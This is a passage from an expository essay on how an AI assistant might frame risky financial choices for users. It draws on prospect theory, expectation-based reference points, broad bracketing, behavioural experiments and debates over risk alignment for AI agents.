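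Many experiments seem to show that people measure gains and losses from the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin replied that the participants in nearly all of them probably expected to keep what they had, so the results also fit the theory that people measure from what they expected. Likewise, the two defaults give the same reference point for the $50,000 user if they expected nothing to change, and differ only when a user expected something else.

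### A model in which plans set the reference point

The model adds two things together: the value of the outcome itself, and a feeling of gain or loss compared with what the person expected. For modest sums, the first part is close to the amount of money. If *w* is the outcome and *r* is the expected outcome, the score is

*w* + *v(w − r)*,

where *v* is the straight-line function from the earlier examples, which multiplies losses by 2.25. This version gives money and feelings equal weight. The calculations below count *w* and *r* as changes from $50,000, which makes no difference to the comparisons.

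People often expect a range of outcomes. In that case, the model compares each possible outcome with each expected one and averages the results. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 has mixed feelings, because $50 is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100.

If the user expects to keep the money, keeping it scores 0. The gamble is worth $500 on average, but the feelings of gain and loss average −750, as in the original example, so the gamble scores −250 in total and the user keeps the money.

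If the user expects to gamble and does, there are four equally likely combinations of outcome and expectation. In two of them, the outcome matches the expectation. In the third, the user wins when they might have lost, a gain of $5,000. In the fourth, they lose when they might have won, a loss of $5,000 that counts as −11,250. The average is (5,000 − 11,250) / 4 = −1,562.5, and adding the gamble's average payoff of $500 gives −1,062.5. If the user backs out instead, they miss a possible $3,000, which counts as −6,750, and avoid a possible loss of $2,000, which counts as 2,000. The average of these is −2,375, which is worse than −1,062.5, so the user gambles.

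| What the user expected to do | Score for keeping the money | Score for gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | −250 | Keep |
| Gamble | −2,375 | −1,062.5 | Gamble |

Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if a person who expected to follow it would want to carry it out. Both plans qualify here. An assistant that matches expectations would warn the first user about losing $2,000 and remind the second that declining gives up a chance at $3,000, so each would hear a reason to do what they already planned.

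In the model, the preferred personal equilibrium is the highest-scoring plan among those the person would carry out. Here that plan is to keep the money, which scores 0, while gambling scores −1,062.5. But a user who already expects to gamble can't get that 0 by changing their mind at the last minute, because keeping the money scores −2,375 until they get used to the new plan.

A user who is less loss averse may not stick to a plan to keep the money. With a lambda of 1.54, which Zeif and Yechiam estimated for losses of around $100, a user who expected to keep the money would score 460 by gambling, so they would abandon the plan. Gambling becomes the only equilibrium, with a score of −175, although a user who could firmly commit to keeping the money would score 0. Kőszegi and Rabin argued in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* that people are more cautious when they commit to a decision well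 in advance, because they have time to get used to it. An assistant's user might therefore want different things from a choice that takes effect today and one that takes effect next year.

### Why an assistant might match expectations

The argument for this default is that it describes an outcome as the user is likely to feel it. If a user expected a $5,000 bonus and received $3,000, an assistant that calls the bonus a gain misses why the user is upset. The user may also have practical reasons to be upset, such as having already paid a deposit while counting on the full $5,000.

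Matching expectations also accounts more naturally for planned spending. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person with an even chance of having to pay $100, who can buy full insurance for $55. If the person expected to pay nothing, the premium feels like a certain loss, and they may prefer to risk paying the $100. If they had budgeted for the premium, paying it is not a loss. Going without insurance would then mean either losing $45 or gaining $55 compared with the budget, and a person who gives losses twice the weight of gains buys the insurance. An assistant that always measured from the current bank balance would describe the premium as a loss, but most people don't think of a bill they planned to pay that way.

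The same accuracy can encourage a disappointed user to take risks. For the user who had counted on $52,000, declining scores −4,500 and gambling scores −3,500, so they gamble. They would have declined if they had expected $50,000. An assistant that keeps mentioning the missing $2,000 may describe the user's feelings correctly but make the shortfall harder to accept.

### Savings accounts that feel like losses

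People may feel such a shortfall even when none of their options can lose money. In two experiments in *When a gain becomes a loss*, Trueblood and Sussman asked people recruited online to imagine financial situations, such as having $67,000 in assets and $1,000 in debt. Participants predicted what their assets would be in a year. In a separate task, they chose between two accounts for half of their assets. One paid 2% interest, or $670 in this example. The other paid no interest but offered a 0.8% chance of winning $83,750, also worth $670 on average.

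Neither account could lose money. But someone who expects their assets to grow by 5% would expect $1,675 from the $33,500 they invest, so the 2% interest leaves them $1,005 short, and only the prize could put them ahead. Most of the typical predictions were above 2%. Participants still preferred the interest overall, choosing the prize account between 24% and 39% of the time, depending on the group. They chose it more often in situations where people predicted faster growth.

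Trueblood and Sussman then compared versions of prospect theory with different reference points. The version that used predicted growth fitted the choices much better than the version that measured from zero. It scored 1,959 against 2,100 in the first experiment and 1,430 against 1,545 in the second, on a measure of fit where lower is better and a difference of 10 is strong evidence. Shuffling the predictions among the situations removed the advantage, so it didn't come simply from having a reference point above zero.

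The analysis doesn't show that a particular person's expectation guided that person's choice, because individual predictions were too erratic to use and the researchers took the median prediction for each situation instead. Participants also predicted the fastest growth when assets were small, and people may be more willing to gamble with small sums for reasons unrelated to their expectations.

In a survey in May and June 2020, 4,606 Americans answered questions about their own finances and divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stock market fund and a bond that paid a certain 2%. Those who expected their assets to grow by at least 2% put about 5 percentage points more into stocks than those who expected a decline, after the researchers accounted for income and expectations about the stock market. Those who expected growth of less than 2% put in about 2 points less than those who expected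 a decline. This roughly fits the idea that the bond felt like a loss only to people who expected more than 2%, but the difference is small and other traits of optimistic people could explain it. All the choices in the experiments and the survey were hypothetical.

### Laboratory tests of expectations

A stronger test is to change what people expect and see whether their behaviour changes. Abeler and colleagues (2011) paid people for a tedious task, but each person had an even chance of receiving a fixed sum instead of their earnings. The fixed sum didn't depend on how much they worked, so in standard economic theory it should not have affected their effort. People worked longer when the fixed sum was larger, as if they wanted to avoid ending up with less than they might have had.

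Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave people an object and varied the chance that they could exchange it. People were more reluctant to give up an object they had expected to keep, which also supported the theory. Heffetz and List (2014) ran similar tests, and *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) lists their work among several later studies with limited or contradictory effects.

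Campos-Mercade and colleagues suspected that opposite reactions were offsetting each other in the averages. Some people are gain-seeking: they give gains more weight than losses and have a lambda below 1. The theory predicts that a change in expectations will affect them in the opposite way to loss-averse people. The researchers therefore measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing their expectations.

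In the first experiment, 500 people recruited through a university laboratory in San Diego chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however many rows they transcribed. When the chance of the $20 rose from 5% to 45%, people chose to do about 26% more work. The increase was larger for more loss-averse people. Gain-seeking people also did slightly more, although the theory predicted they would do less.

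In the second experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn received an object, such as a thermos, and could swap it for another, such as a picnic mat. For some, the decision was final. Others faced a 50% chance of having to swap even if they chose to keep the object, so they could be certain of the outcome only by agreeing to swap. Loss-averse people should dislike the uncertainty and swap more often, and gain-seeking people should swap less often.

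On average, the forced swap made no difference, and about 38% of people agreed to swap in both conditions. Taken alone, this average would have looked like evidence against the theory. But the effect rose by about 22 percentage points for each one-point increase in lambda, changing from negative to positive at a lambda of about 1.5 rather than the predicted 1.

This is good evidence that expectations affect people differently, and weaker evidence for the exact model. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that the status quo, attention and other influences probably matter too. In both experiments, about three quarters of people were loss-averse and one quarter gain-seeking. The gain-seeking share may be higher outside universities. The researchers cite Chapman and colleagues (2024), who found that up to 59% of the general population is gain-seeking.

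An assistant would also have trouble telling these users apart. In the San Diego experiment, people's attitudes to gains and losses in money lotteries correlated at only 0.09 with their attitudes in the work task, and their lottery answers didn't predict how they responded to the change in expectations. Knowing that a user dislikes bets may therefore reveal little about how they would react to a disappointing salary.

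Those two experiments dealt with work and swaps. For risky choices about money, Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study of the television game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants can sell their chance at an unknown prize for a guaranteed sum. Contestants who had just received bad news about the prize turned down better offers than other contestants did. They seem to have compared the offers with what they had recently hoped to win, much as the user who counted on $52,000 would. None of these studies involved an assistant that described the options.

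### How long an expectation takes to settle

An assistant that matches the reference point to what the user expected has to know which expectation still matters. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point is the beliefs a person held between first focusing on a decision and shortly before the outcome. Someone who learns that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will stop expecting it at once, but will still feel its absence as a loss five minutes later. The theory doesn't specify how long that feeling lasts, which Kőszegi and Rabin called a weakness.

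Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite two experimental studies, Buffat and Senn (2015) and Song (2016), as evidence that reference points adapt rapidly. In their own work experiment, however, they found that people responded less to the change in expectations than the model predicted, and they mention slow adjustment as one possible reason. Expectations about small payments in a laboratory may also fade faster than expectations about a house or a career.

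What an assistant should write depends on how long ago the user got the news. A user who learned this morning that a $5,000 bonus would be $3,000 probably still compares it with $5,000. If they come back in three months to ask about investing the money, mentioning the missing $2,000 could revive a disappointment they had got over.

### Can an assistant create the expectation it matches?

Users often ask assistants what is likely to happen, and the answers can become their expectations. If an assistant tells a user that they will probably take a gamble, and later describes the options relative to that expectation, declining will look like a loss. If the user gambles as a result, the forecast will come true, but nothing in the user's behaviour would reveal that it contributed to the choice.

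In the model, the forecast doesn't even have to be very convincing. Let *q* be the probability that the user assigns to gambling. Averaging the scores in the table with these weights, gambling beats keeping the money by

−250 + 1,562.5*q*,

which is positive when *q* is above 16%. A user who was sure they would decline would therefore switch if the assistant persuaded them that there was a one-in-five chance they would accept. With a lambda of 3, the threshold is 40%. These figures depend on this gamble and on a simplified model, but they show how little it can take to move someone from one equilibrium to the other.

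Salespeople use this effect. Kőszegi and Rabin describe car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the buyer has got used to the idea of owning the car, when walking away feels like losing it. The tactic can backfire if the new price is too far above the promised one, because paying it feels like a large loss of money.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by having the assistant use only expectations the user formed before the conversation. This works reasonably well for someone who has been considering a job offer for weeks and had a salary in mind from the start. The assistant can measure gains and losses from that salary instead of from its own forecasts.

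This default helps less when the user first hears about an option from the assistant. The user had no expectation about that option, so the assistant can only use what they expected before, which was usually to keep what they had. The default then produces the same description as using the status quo as the reference point. For people who consult an assistant regularly, an expectation they held before today's conversation may have come from an earlier one. And if the expectation came from a car dealer's false promise, an assistant that measures from the promised price helps the dealer make the sale.

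The rule also can't stop a forecast from affecting the user. Suppose the user expected to have $50,000, and the assistant predicts that an investment will bring this to $55,000. Under the rule, the assistant still measures from $50,000, but the user may start to measure from $55,000. The description would then no longer match what the user feels, and that match was the reason for choosing this default. If the assistant updates the reference point to $55,000, it is again matching an expectation it created. Refusing to make forecasts would avoid this problem, but users need forecasts to judge a risk.

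An assistant can at least tell the user where an expectation came from. "This is $2,000 less than you told me in March you were counting on" lets the user decide whether the old figure still matters. If the figure was the assistant's own forecast, the assistant should add that the money was never certain. If it was a dealer's quote, the assistant should add that the dealer has since withdrawn it.

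## Showing the risk as part of a portfolio

The other defaults describe one gamble at a time. A portfolio view still needs a reference point, usually what the user has now, but the user compares it only with the combined result of all the gambles.

Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each decision as unique, which makes them too cautious because they overlook how far the results of many risks even out. In *Choice Bracketing* (1999), Read, Loewenstein and Rabin argued more generally that considering choices together, or "broad bracketing", usually leaves people better off by their own standards because they can take all the consequences into account.

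Kahneman and Lovallo also described an opposite error, in which people forecast too optimistically because they rely on their plans and neglect how similar plans turned out. If a portfolio view removes a user's caution but not their optimism, they may accept a series of gambles with worse odds than they think. An assistant that combines risks therefore needs realistic probabilities for each one.

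### Ten copies of the same gamble

Suppose the user with $50,000 can take ten independent gambles, each with an even chance of gaining $3,000 or losing $2,000. If they win *k* of the ten, their overall result in dollars is

3,000*k* − 2,000(10 − *k*) = 5,000*k* − 20,000.

They break even with four wins, so they lose money overall only if they win three or fewer. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses, 176 (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), or 17%, have three or fewer wins.

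The ten gambles gain $5,000 on average. Adding up the losses in the 176 losing sequences and dividing by 1,024 gives $1,191. A lambda of 2.25 counts those losses an extra 1.25 times, so the combined score is

5,000 − 1.25 × 1,191 ≈ +3,511.

A user who judged the same gambles one by one would score each at −750 and refuse them all.

| Number of gambles | Chance of an overall loss | Worst result | Combined score |
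|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −$2,000 | −750 |
| 2 | 25% | −$4,000 | −250 |
| 3 | 50% | −$6,000 | +94 |
| 10 | 17% | −$20,000 | +3,511 |

Three gambles are enough to change the answer, even though they are as likely as one gamble to end in a loss. In three of the four losing sequences, the loss is only $1,000. An assistant that gave only the chance of losing would leave out how small most of these losses are and how the worst possible loss grows with each added gamble.

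### Choosing separately can waste money

Whether ten gambles are attractive depends on how the user feels about losses. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper on framing contains an example in which those feelings don't matter. People chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss.

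Together, those two options give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options that most people turned down give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined versions, everyone chose the better one. Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test with real money in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*. In their test, 28% of people chose the worse pair, 11% chose the better one, and the rest chose other combinations.

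Someone who fails this test isn't bracketing broadly, but they may be confused rather than bracketing narrowly. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports experiments that could tell the difference. Participants made several related choices about risky investments, dividing money between people, or shopping for fictitious goods, and their payment depended on the total. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way from one set of options whatever the other sets contain, while a broad bracketer should reach the same total whenever the same totals are available. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, broad bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%. These figures adjust for how wide a range of choices each model allows. Without the adjustment, 40% to 43% of people in each experiment were consistent with narrow bracketing, and no more than 16% with broad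 bracketing.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, found that online workers bracketed narrowly even when doing so saved them only trivial arithmetic. They asked the workers how much extra pay they would need to decode 30 sequences of letters instead of 15. One group saw the total work and total pay. Another group was told they had to decode 15 sequences anyway, and saw only the additional work and pay. The totals were the same for both groups, but in one scenario the first group wanted an extra $2.88 on average and the second only $2.07. The second group could have found the totals by adding 15 to 15 and $2 to the pay on offer, so Fallucchi and Kaufmann concluded that narrow bracketing was a mistake. An assistant can easily do this kind of addition for a user.

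### Samuelson's "fallacy of large numbers"

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, and the probability of that is above 99%.

Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), called this reasoning a fallacy because the colleague considered how likely he was to lose but neglected how much he could lose, which had grown from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson then proved that if someone who maximises the expected utility of their wealth would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach during a series of such bets, they must also refuse the series.

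The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, the person would prefer not to play the 100th, so they prefer 99 tosses to 100. The same argument applies to the 99th toss, then the 98th, and so on until none are left.

The theorem doesn't apply to the user with $50,000 if they keep measuring gains and losses from $50,000 throughout, so in that case it doesn't defeat the argument for showing them ten gambles together. After winning the first gamble they have $53,000, and the next gamble leaves them with $56,000 or $51,000. Neither is a loss, so they accept. After losing the first they have $48,000. Stopping scores −4,500 and gambling again scores −4,000, so they also accept. They would refuse the gamble at $50,000 but accept it at $53,000 or $48,000, which breaks the theorem's condition.

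The answer changes if the user treats each new balance as the reference point. Each gamble then scores −750 on its own, and the combined score of +3,511 no longer describes how the series would feel. A portfolio view is better suited to someone who will wait for the overall result than to someone who will check after every gamble.

Samuelson also warned against applying his theorem too broadly, because a person might refuse one bet now but accept it if they were richer, in which case a long series could be worth taking. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) identified conditions under which people who maximise expected utility would accept a long enough series of good bets that they would refuse individually. Those conditions exclude the common assumption that people become steadily less averse to a given risk as they get richer. In *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute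 Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) found that, under that assumption, people need more wealth to accept several gambles than to accept one. In one example, a person needs $401 to accept a single even bet to win $200 or lose $100, and $1,103 to accept 11 of them.

The logarithmic utility used earlier for final amounts fits this pattern. A user needed $6,000 to accept one gamble. They would need about $6,600 to accept two and more than $20,000 to accept ten, because ten losses in a row would wipe out a user with only $20,000. A user with $50,000 would accept either one or ten. A user with less than $6,000 has good reason to refuse one gamble, and adding nine more would not improve the offer.

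Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for 100 smaller bets, each to win $2 or lose $1. The user with $50,000 could split one gamble into ten independent parts, each to gain $300 or lose $200. The most they could lose is still $2,000, but the chance of losing that much falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,024, and the combined score is +351. An assistant that shows this option helps the user spread a risk they were already considering, whereas one that shows ten full-sized gambles asks them to take on more risk.

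### When a portfolio view misleads

The calculation for ten gambles assumes they are independent. If one event settles all ten, the user gains $30,000 or loses $20,000, and the score is −7,500. If one event settles five and a separate event settles the other five, the score is still negative, at −1,250. Many of the shares in a ten-company portfolio could fall together in a recession, even though they may look like ten separate risks.

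A user may also never get the other nine chances. Someone deciding whether to settle a lawsuit can't expect to face nine more like it, so a chart of ten would include money they will never have a chance to win.

They may still have other risks, and broad bracketing can include those. Suppose the user's house is equally likely to rise or fall in value by $20,000 this year. Measured from today's price, that risk scores −12,500 on its own. If the user also takes the gamble, and its result is independent of house prices, the four equally likely outcomes are gains of $23,000 and $18,000 and losses of $17,000 and $22,000. Together they score about −11,690, so taking the gamble raises the score by about 810 points. The gamble rarely determines whether the year ends in an overall gain or loss, so its higher average matters more.

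If the gamble is an investment in local property that pays off only when house prices rise, the outcomes are a gain of $23,000 or a loss of $22,000. The score falls to −13,250, and the user should refuse. An assistant therefore needs information about the user's other risks and whether they tend to go wrong at the same time, and it will often have to ask for it.

Finally, a favourable average doesn't help a user who runs out of money before the series ends. A user with only $5,000 has a 25% chance of losing the first two gambles, which would leave them with $1,000, too little to cover a third loss. They might then have to stop before any later wins could make up for these losses.

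A portfolio view works best for small, independent choices that recur, such as whether to buy extended warranties. For example, a user might be offered a $60 warranty on each of 20 appliances, each with a 5% chance of needing a $500 repair. Buying every warranty would cost $1,200, while repairs would cost $500 on average. The user would pay more without the warranties only if at least three appliances broke, which has a probability of about 8%. A user who would pay $60 to avoid a single $500 bill may find the warranties expensive after seeing these totals.

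### Do combined results change decisions?

Most research on this question concerns myopic loss aversion, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler's term for loss aversion combined with a tendency to judge results over short periods. In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) gave people a series of bets, each with a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-in-three chance of losing it. Some chose a stake and saw the result every round, while others chose their stakes for three rounds in advance and saw the results together. Those who saw the results every round bet less.

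Loss aversion can explain this. A single bet loses two times out of three, but three equal bets lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens 30% of the time. With a lambda of 1.5, a single $1 bet scores −0.17, and three $1 bets together score +0.06. But the people who saw results less often also had fewer chances to change their stakes, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the description alone.

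In a 1999 study, Benartzi and Thaler showed people past returns on shares and bonds and asked how they would invest for retirement. People put less into shares when the chart showed one-year returns than when it showed 30-year returns, although the investments were the same. *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle* (Wesslen, Karduni and colleagues, 2021) repeated this online with 198 people who owned financial assets. Everyone was investing for 30 years and earned a small bonus that depended on simulated results. With bar charts like the original ones, people again put much less into shares when they saw one-year returns. The amount in shares rose with the period shown and levelled off at around 15 years.

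Wesslen and colleagues then assigned participants to one of eight displays. With most displays, people still put less into shares when they saw the one-year view, by up to about 20 percentage points. With a smooth probability curve, they put about 60% into shares whichever period they saw. Each display had only about 25 participants, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain. The researchers treated 100% in shares as the best answer because it has the highest average return, but a cautious saver could reasonably disagree.

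An assistant that copied these charts could also make a risky long-term investment look safer than it is, because the charts showed average returns per year. Those averages vary much less over 30 years than over one, but the final amounts still vary widely. For example, $50,000 grows to about $162,000 after 30 years at an average of 4% a year, and to about $872,000 at 10%.

*Decision Support for Retirement Portfolio Management* (Looney and Hardin, 2009) tested a website, which is closer to how people use an assistant. In the study, 159 members of retirement plans managed a portfolio over a simulated 30 years. Participants invested less conservatively when the site showed possible payoffs over long periods. When it showed short periods, they also invested less conservatively if the site limited how often they could make decisions or suggested a fairly aggressive portfolio. An assistant could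 imitate any of these features, but a suggested portfolio is advice, and a limit on decisions takes away some of the user's control.

All these studies used investments with a positive average return, so a display that simply encouraged people to gamble would have looked like an improvement. *Is broad bracketing always better?* (Webb and Shu, 2017) also included bad gambles. In its second study, 291 people chose between a sure amount and a gamble repeated many times. For one good gamble, the choice was between a sure $3 and 120 rounds with an even chance of winning 25 cents or losing 15 cents, worth $6 on average. In the bad gambles, the sure amount was a loss, but smaller than the gamble's average loss. One group read a description, a second also saw dots representing every round, and a third saw the probabilities of the combined outcomes. The table shows how many chose the gamble.

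| Type of gamble | Description only | Description and dots | Combined outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains money on average | 63.0% | 53.0% | 77.5% |
| Loses money on average | 41.7% | 44.9% | 12.0% |
| Can only lose money | 36.5% | 41.4% | 9.5% |

Seeing combined outcomes made people more likely to take good gambles and much less likely to take bad ones. The dots, which emphasised the number of rounds without adding up the results, made no significant difference. An assistant that says "remember that you'll face many choices like this" may therefore achieve little unless it also works out the totals.

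Leaving rare outcomes out of the display can also affect the choice. In an earlier study with 144 people, Webb and Shu found that 77% took a good gamble when the chart omitted outcomes with a probability below 1%, compared with 65% when it showed every outcome. The same cut-off would hide losses of $15,000 and $20,000, the two worst results of the ten $3,000-or-$2,000 gambles and the ones a user most needs to know about before agreeing to all ten.

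*Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2016) provides the main evidence against relying on this default. The researchers gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds for a year, and paid them whatever the money was worth at the end. Participants could change their investments at any time. The researchers varied whether people saw returns weekly or every six months, for each fund or for the whole portfolio, and whether charts of past returns covered one year or five. They also let some people see past returns for any mix of the funds. None of these changes significantly increased the proportion invested in shares, and the study was large enough to rule out increases of more than 2 to 4 percentage points.

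Seeing either the one-year or the five-year chart raised the proportion invested in shares by 11 to 12 percentage points compared with seeing no chart. The five-year chart made American shares look more attractive than the one-year chart did, and international shares less attractive, but the total proportion in shares stayed the same.

Beshears and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why earlier studies had found an effect. They reproduced the Gneezy and Potters result with the original bet, which gained 250% or lost everything. The effect disappeared when they changed the returns to a 25% gain or a 10% loss, even though the dollars at risk were the same. It also disappeared when people waited weeks for their results instead of seeing them within the hour.

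These studies suggest that adding up the outcomes is most likely to change decisions about simple gambles with known odds. The effect may be small or absent with ordinary investments. None of the studies tested an AI assistant, which could calculate combined outcomes during a conversation and explain them.

### Whose portfolio counts?

A designer could also treat the gambles of all users as a single portfolio. If 1,000 users each accept the gamble independently, together they gain $500,000 on average, and their chance of losing money as a group is less than one in a billion. To the designer, a default that leads users to decline looks like a waste of $500,000.

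An artificial agent such as a self-driving car makes decisions on people's behalf, but it may be unclear whether it should represent its user or the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022).

In one of Thoma's examples, a system can send a rescue team to only one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the first accident, and Thoma argues that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who had to set a rule for 100 independent cases would expect to save 150 people by always choosing the second accident, and only 100 by always choosing the first. The chance that the riskier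 rule would save fewer people is below 0.5%. It seems unreasonable for the designer not to be risk neutral, which means choosing the option with the best average result.

The coordinator and the designer aren't contradicting each other, because they face different choices. Thoma explains why we can't always expect a user to accept the designer's rule. If every self-driving car adopted a style of driving that prevented traffic jams, each user would benefit from the others doing the same. But when the risks are independent, nobody's odds improve because other people take the same gamble, so the designer's rule only replaces a cautious choice with a risk-neutral one.

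Gains to other users don't compensate a user who loses. If 1,000 users accept, about 500 will lose and end up with $48,000 each. The average total gain of $500,000 is summed across separate bank accounts, and those who lost have no claim on the winners' money. A person who takes ten gambles, by contrast, both receives the gains and bears the losses.

Users could compensate each other if they agreed to share their results. If ten users each took one gamble and split the total equally, each would get the same +351 score as from splitting a single gamble into ten parts. Samuelson made a similar point about the owners of an insurance company, who reduce their individual risks by dividing them among more people. An assistant that encourages everyone to gamble separately does not spread the risk in this way.

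A risk-neutral default may benefit most users in the long run if they each consult the assistant many times. But this depends on each user's own series of decisions. The default benefits a user in the long run only if that user will face enough independent risks and can recover from early losses.

Representing the user also has a drawback. If every loss-averse user declines the risk, the group almost certainly ends up poorer than if all had taken it. Thoma thinks defenders of this approach may find such results hard to accept. But people reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, and Thoma regards this as a promising reason to let individuals decide. For an agent that must choose for someone whose attitude to risk it doesn't know, Thoma mentions the option of adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude.

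Thoma was writing about machines that act. If an assistant only describes a gamble, the user can still refuse it, whichever portfolio the designer had in mind. But if the user has authorised the assistant to invest without asking each time, a designer who programs it to maximise the total across all users has accepted the gamble on that user's behalf.

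## Letting the user set the reference point, or showing several

Under the first four proposals, the developer decides what users compare their outcomes with. An assistant could instead ask the user for a reference point, or show the same gamble from several.

One reason to ask users is that they differ. In the Moldovan study, even the most common rules for choosing a reference point each described only about 30% of participants. Attitudes to risk vary too. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, 13% to 29% were risk neutral and 6% to 15% sought risk. Users also know things that an assistant can't see, such as a deposit due in June or a brother counting on a loan.

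The best argument for asking users to choose a reference point is that they can then defend it and change it. Someone who compares every option with the amount they need for a deposit can explain why, and can drop the comparison if the purchase falls through. A user who never noticed that the assistant had set a reference point can't explain or change it.

### Five ways to find a reference point

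| Form | What the assistant might ask | What the user might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Is there an amount you need, and by when?" | "I need $52,000 for the deposit." |
| Floor | "Is there an amount you can't fall below?" | "I must not fall below $48,000." |
| Open question | "What result would disappoint you?" | "Having less than I did in January." |
| Menu | "Shall I compare the results with what you have now, compare them with what you expected, or just list the totals?" | "With what I have now." |
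| Inference from past behaviour | "You turned down two investments that could have taken you below $45,000. Should I use that figure again?" | "No, I've paid off the car since then." |

Asking for a target or a floor produces a usable figure only if the user has one. An open question may bring up a comparison the developer never thought of, or it may get a vague answer. A menu is quick, but it limits the user to the comparisons on it. Inferring the reference point takes the least effort and is the easiest to get wrong. For example, a user who refused two investments may have distrusted the seller, so the assistant should check its guess with the user.

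The reference point a user chooses can change the decision. Under the straight-line value function with a lambda of 2.25, the user with $50,000 refuses the gamble if their reference point is between $48,800 and $51,200, and accepts it outside that range. A floor of $48,000 and a target of $52,000 therefore both lead to acceptance, because no result falls below the floor and declining is a certain loss relative to the target. Asking about only one of them may itself steer the user.

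### Targets and floors with real consequences

Missing a target can also have practical consequences, which those scores leave out because they reflect only how the user feels about the target. Suppose the user needs $52,000 on 1 June to buy a home and has no other way to raise the money. However loss averse they are, declining the gamble means losing the home for certain, while accepting gives them an even chance of buying it.

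Behavioural ecologists apply risk-sensitivity theory to such situations. As Lejarraga and Hertwig describe it, an option's value depends on how much it improves an animal's chance of survival. An animal that already has enough energy to survive the night should avoid risks. One that is short of energy should gamble, because a safe but inadequate meal won't keep it alive. In their human example, someone who needs €10,000 for urgent medical treatment would probably prefer a 10% chance of €10,000 to a certain €2,000, although the gamble pays only €1,000 on average.

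In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky suggested that special circumstances can affect a person's aversion to losses. For example, it may rise sharply near the loss that would force them to sell their house and move somewhere less desirable.

The case for gambling is weaker when there are other ways to meet the need. Lejarraga and Hertwig note that one model of animal survival no longer holds if the animal can keep feeding throughout the day or switch to another source of food. Similarly, a home buyer who could borrow $2,000 or persuade the seller to wait a month has much less reason to risk their savings.

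An assistant can find out whether the user needs the full $52,000 by asking, "What happens if you have only $51,000 on that date?" If the seller would choose another buyer, the assistant should include the deposit as a fact when it describes the options: "If you decline, you'll be $2,000 short and will lose the home unless you find the money elsewhere. If you accept, you're equally likely to have the deposit with $1,000 to spare or to be $4,000 short." If nothing would happen and the user just likes the idea of having $52,000, the assistant could mention it once as the user's own goal, without describing every lower amount as a shortfall.

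Still, a goal can matter to someone even if missing it has no practical consequences. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argued that people respond to goals much like other reference points in prospect theory, with loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. Diminishing sensitivity could make a distant goal dangerous, because a person who is already far short of it may hardly feel a further loss.

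*Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, a large field study, found both patterns in runners' satisfaction with their finishing times. It also found a jump in satisfaction at the goal, which prospect theory's value function doesn't include. Reaching a goal seems to be worth something in itself, so an assistant shouldn't dismiss a personal target as mere wording. But the study measured satisfaction, not willingness to gamble, and a user who gambles to reach a savings goal can lose the savings.

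Some users have both a target and a floor. If this user wants $52,000 but must keep at least $49,000, declining meets the floor but misses the target. Accepting gives an even chance of meeting both or missing both. Choosing a reference point can't resolve that conflict, so the assistant should explain it and ask the user which matters more.

### Matching an AI agent to its user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a set of three papers by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, funded by OpenAI, addresses the related problem of what attitude to risk an AI agent should have when it acts for a user. It compares two models. Under the proxy model, the agent represents the user and copies their attitude to risk. Under the off-the-shelf model, the agent is a tool, and users choose from a few versions whose attitudes the developers have set, much as retirement savers choose a conservative,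 moderate or aggressive portfolio.

Which model is better depends partly on why a person's attitude to risk matters. In one of the researchers' examples, a financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and the bet pays off. The client has lost nothing they valued if they were cautious only as a way of getting money, but they have lost something if they also cared about not having such risks taken with their savings. The second view favours the proxy model.

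A proxy needs good evidence about its user. The researchers judged that actual behaviour is a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and that people's descriptions of their general attitude to risk are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude. Questions about particular past decisions are less useful because people forget the details. Lottery questions have a more basic problem, since different methods can give opposite answers about which of two people is more risk averse.

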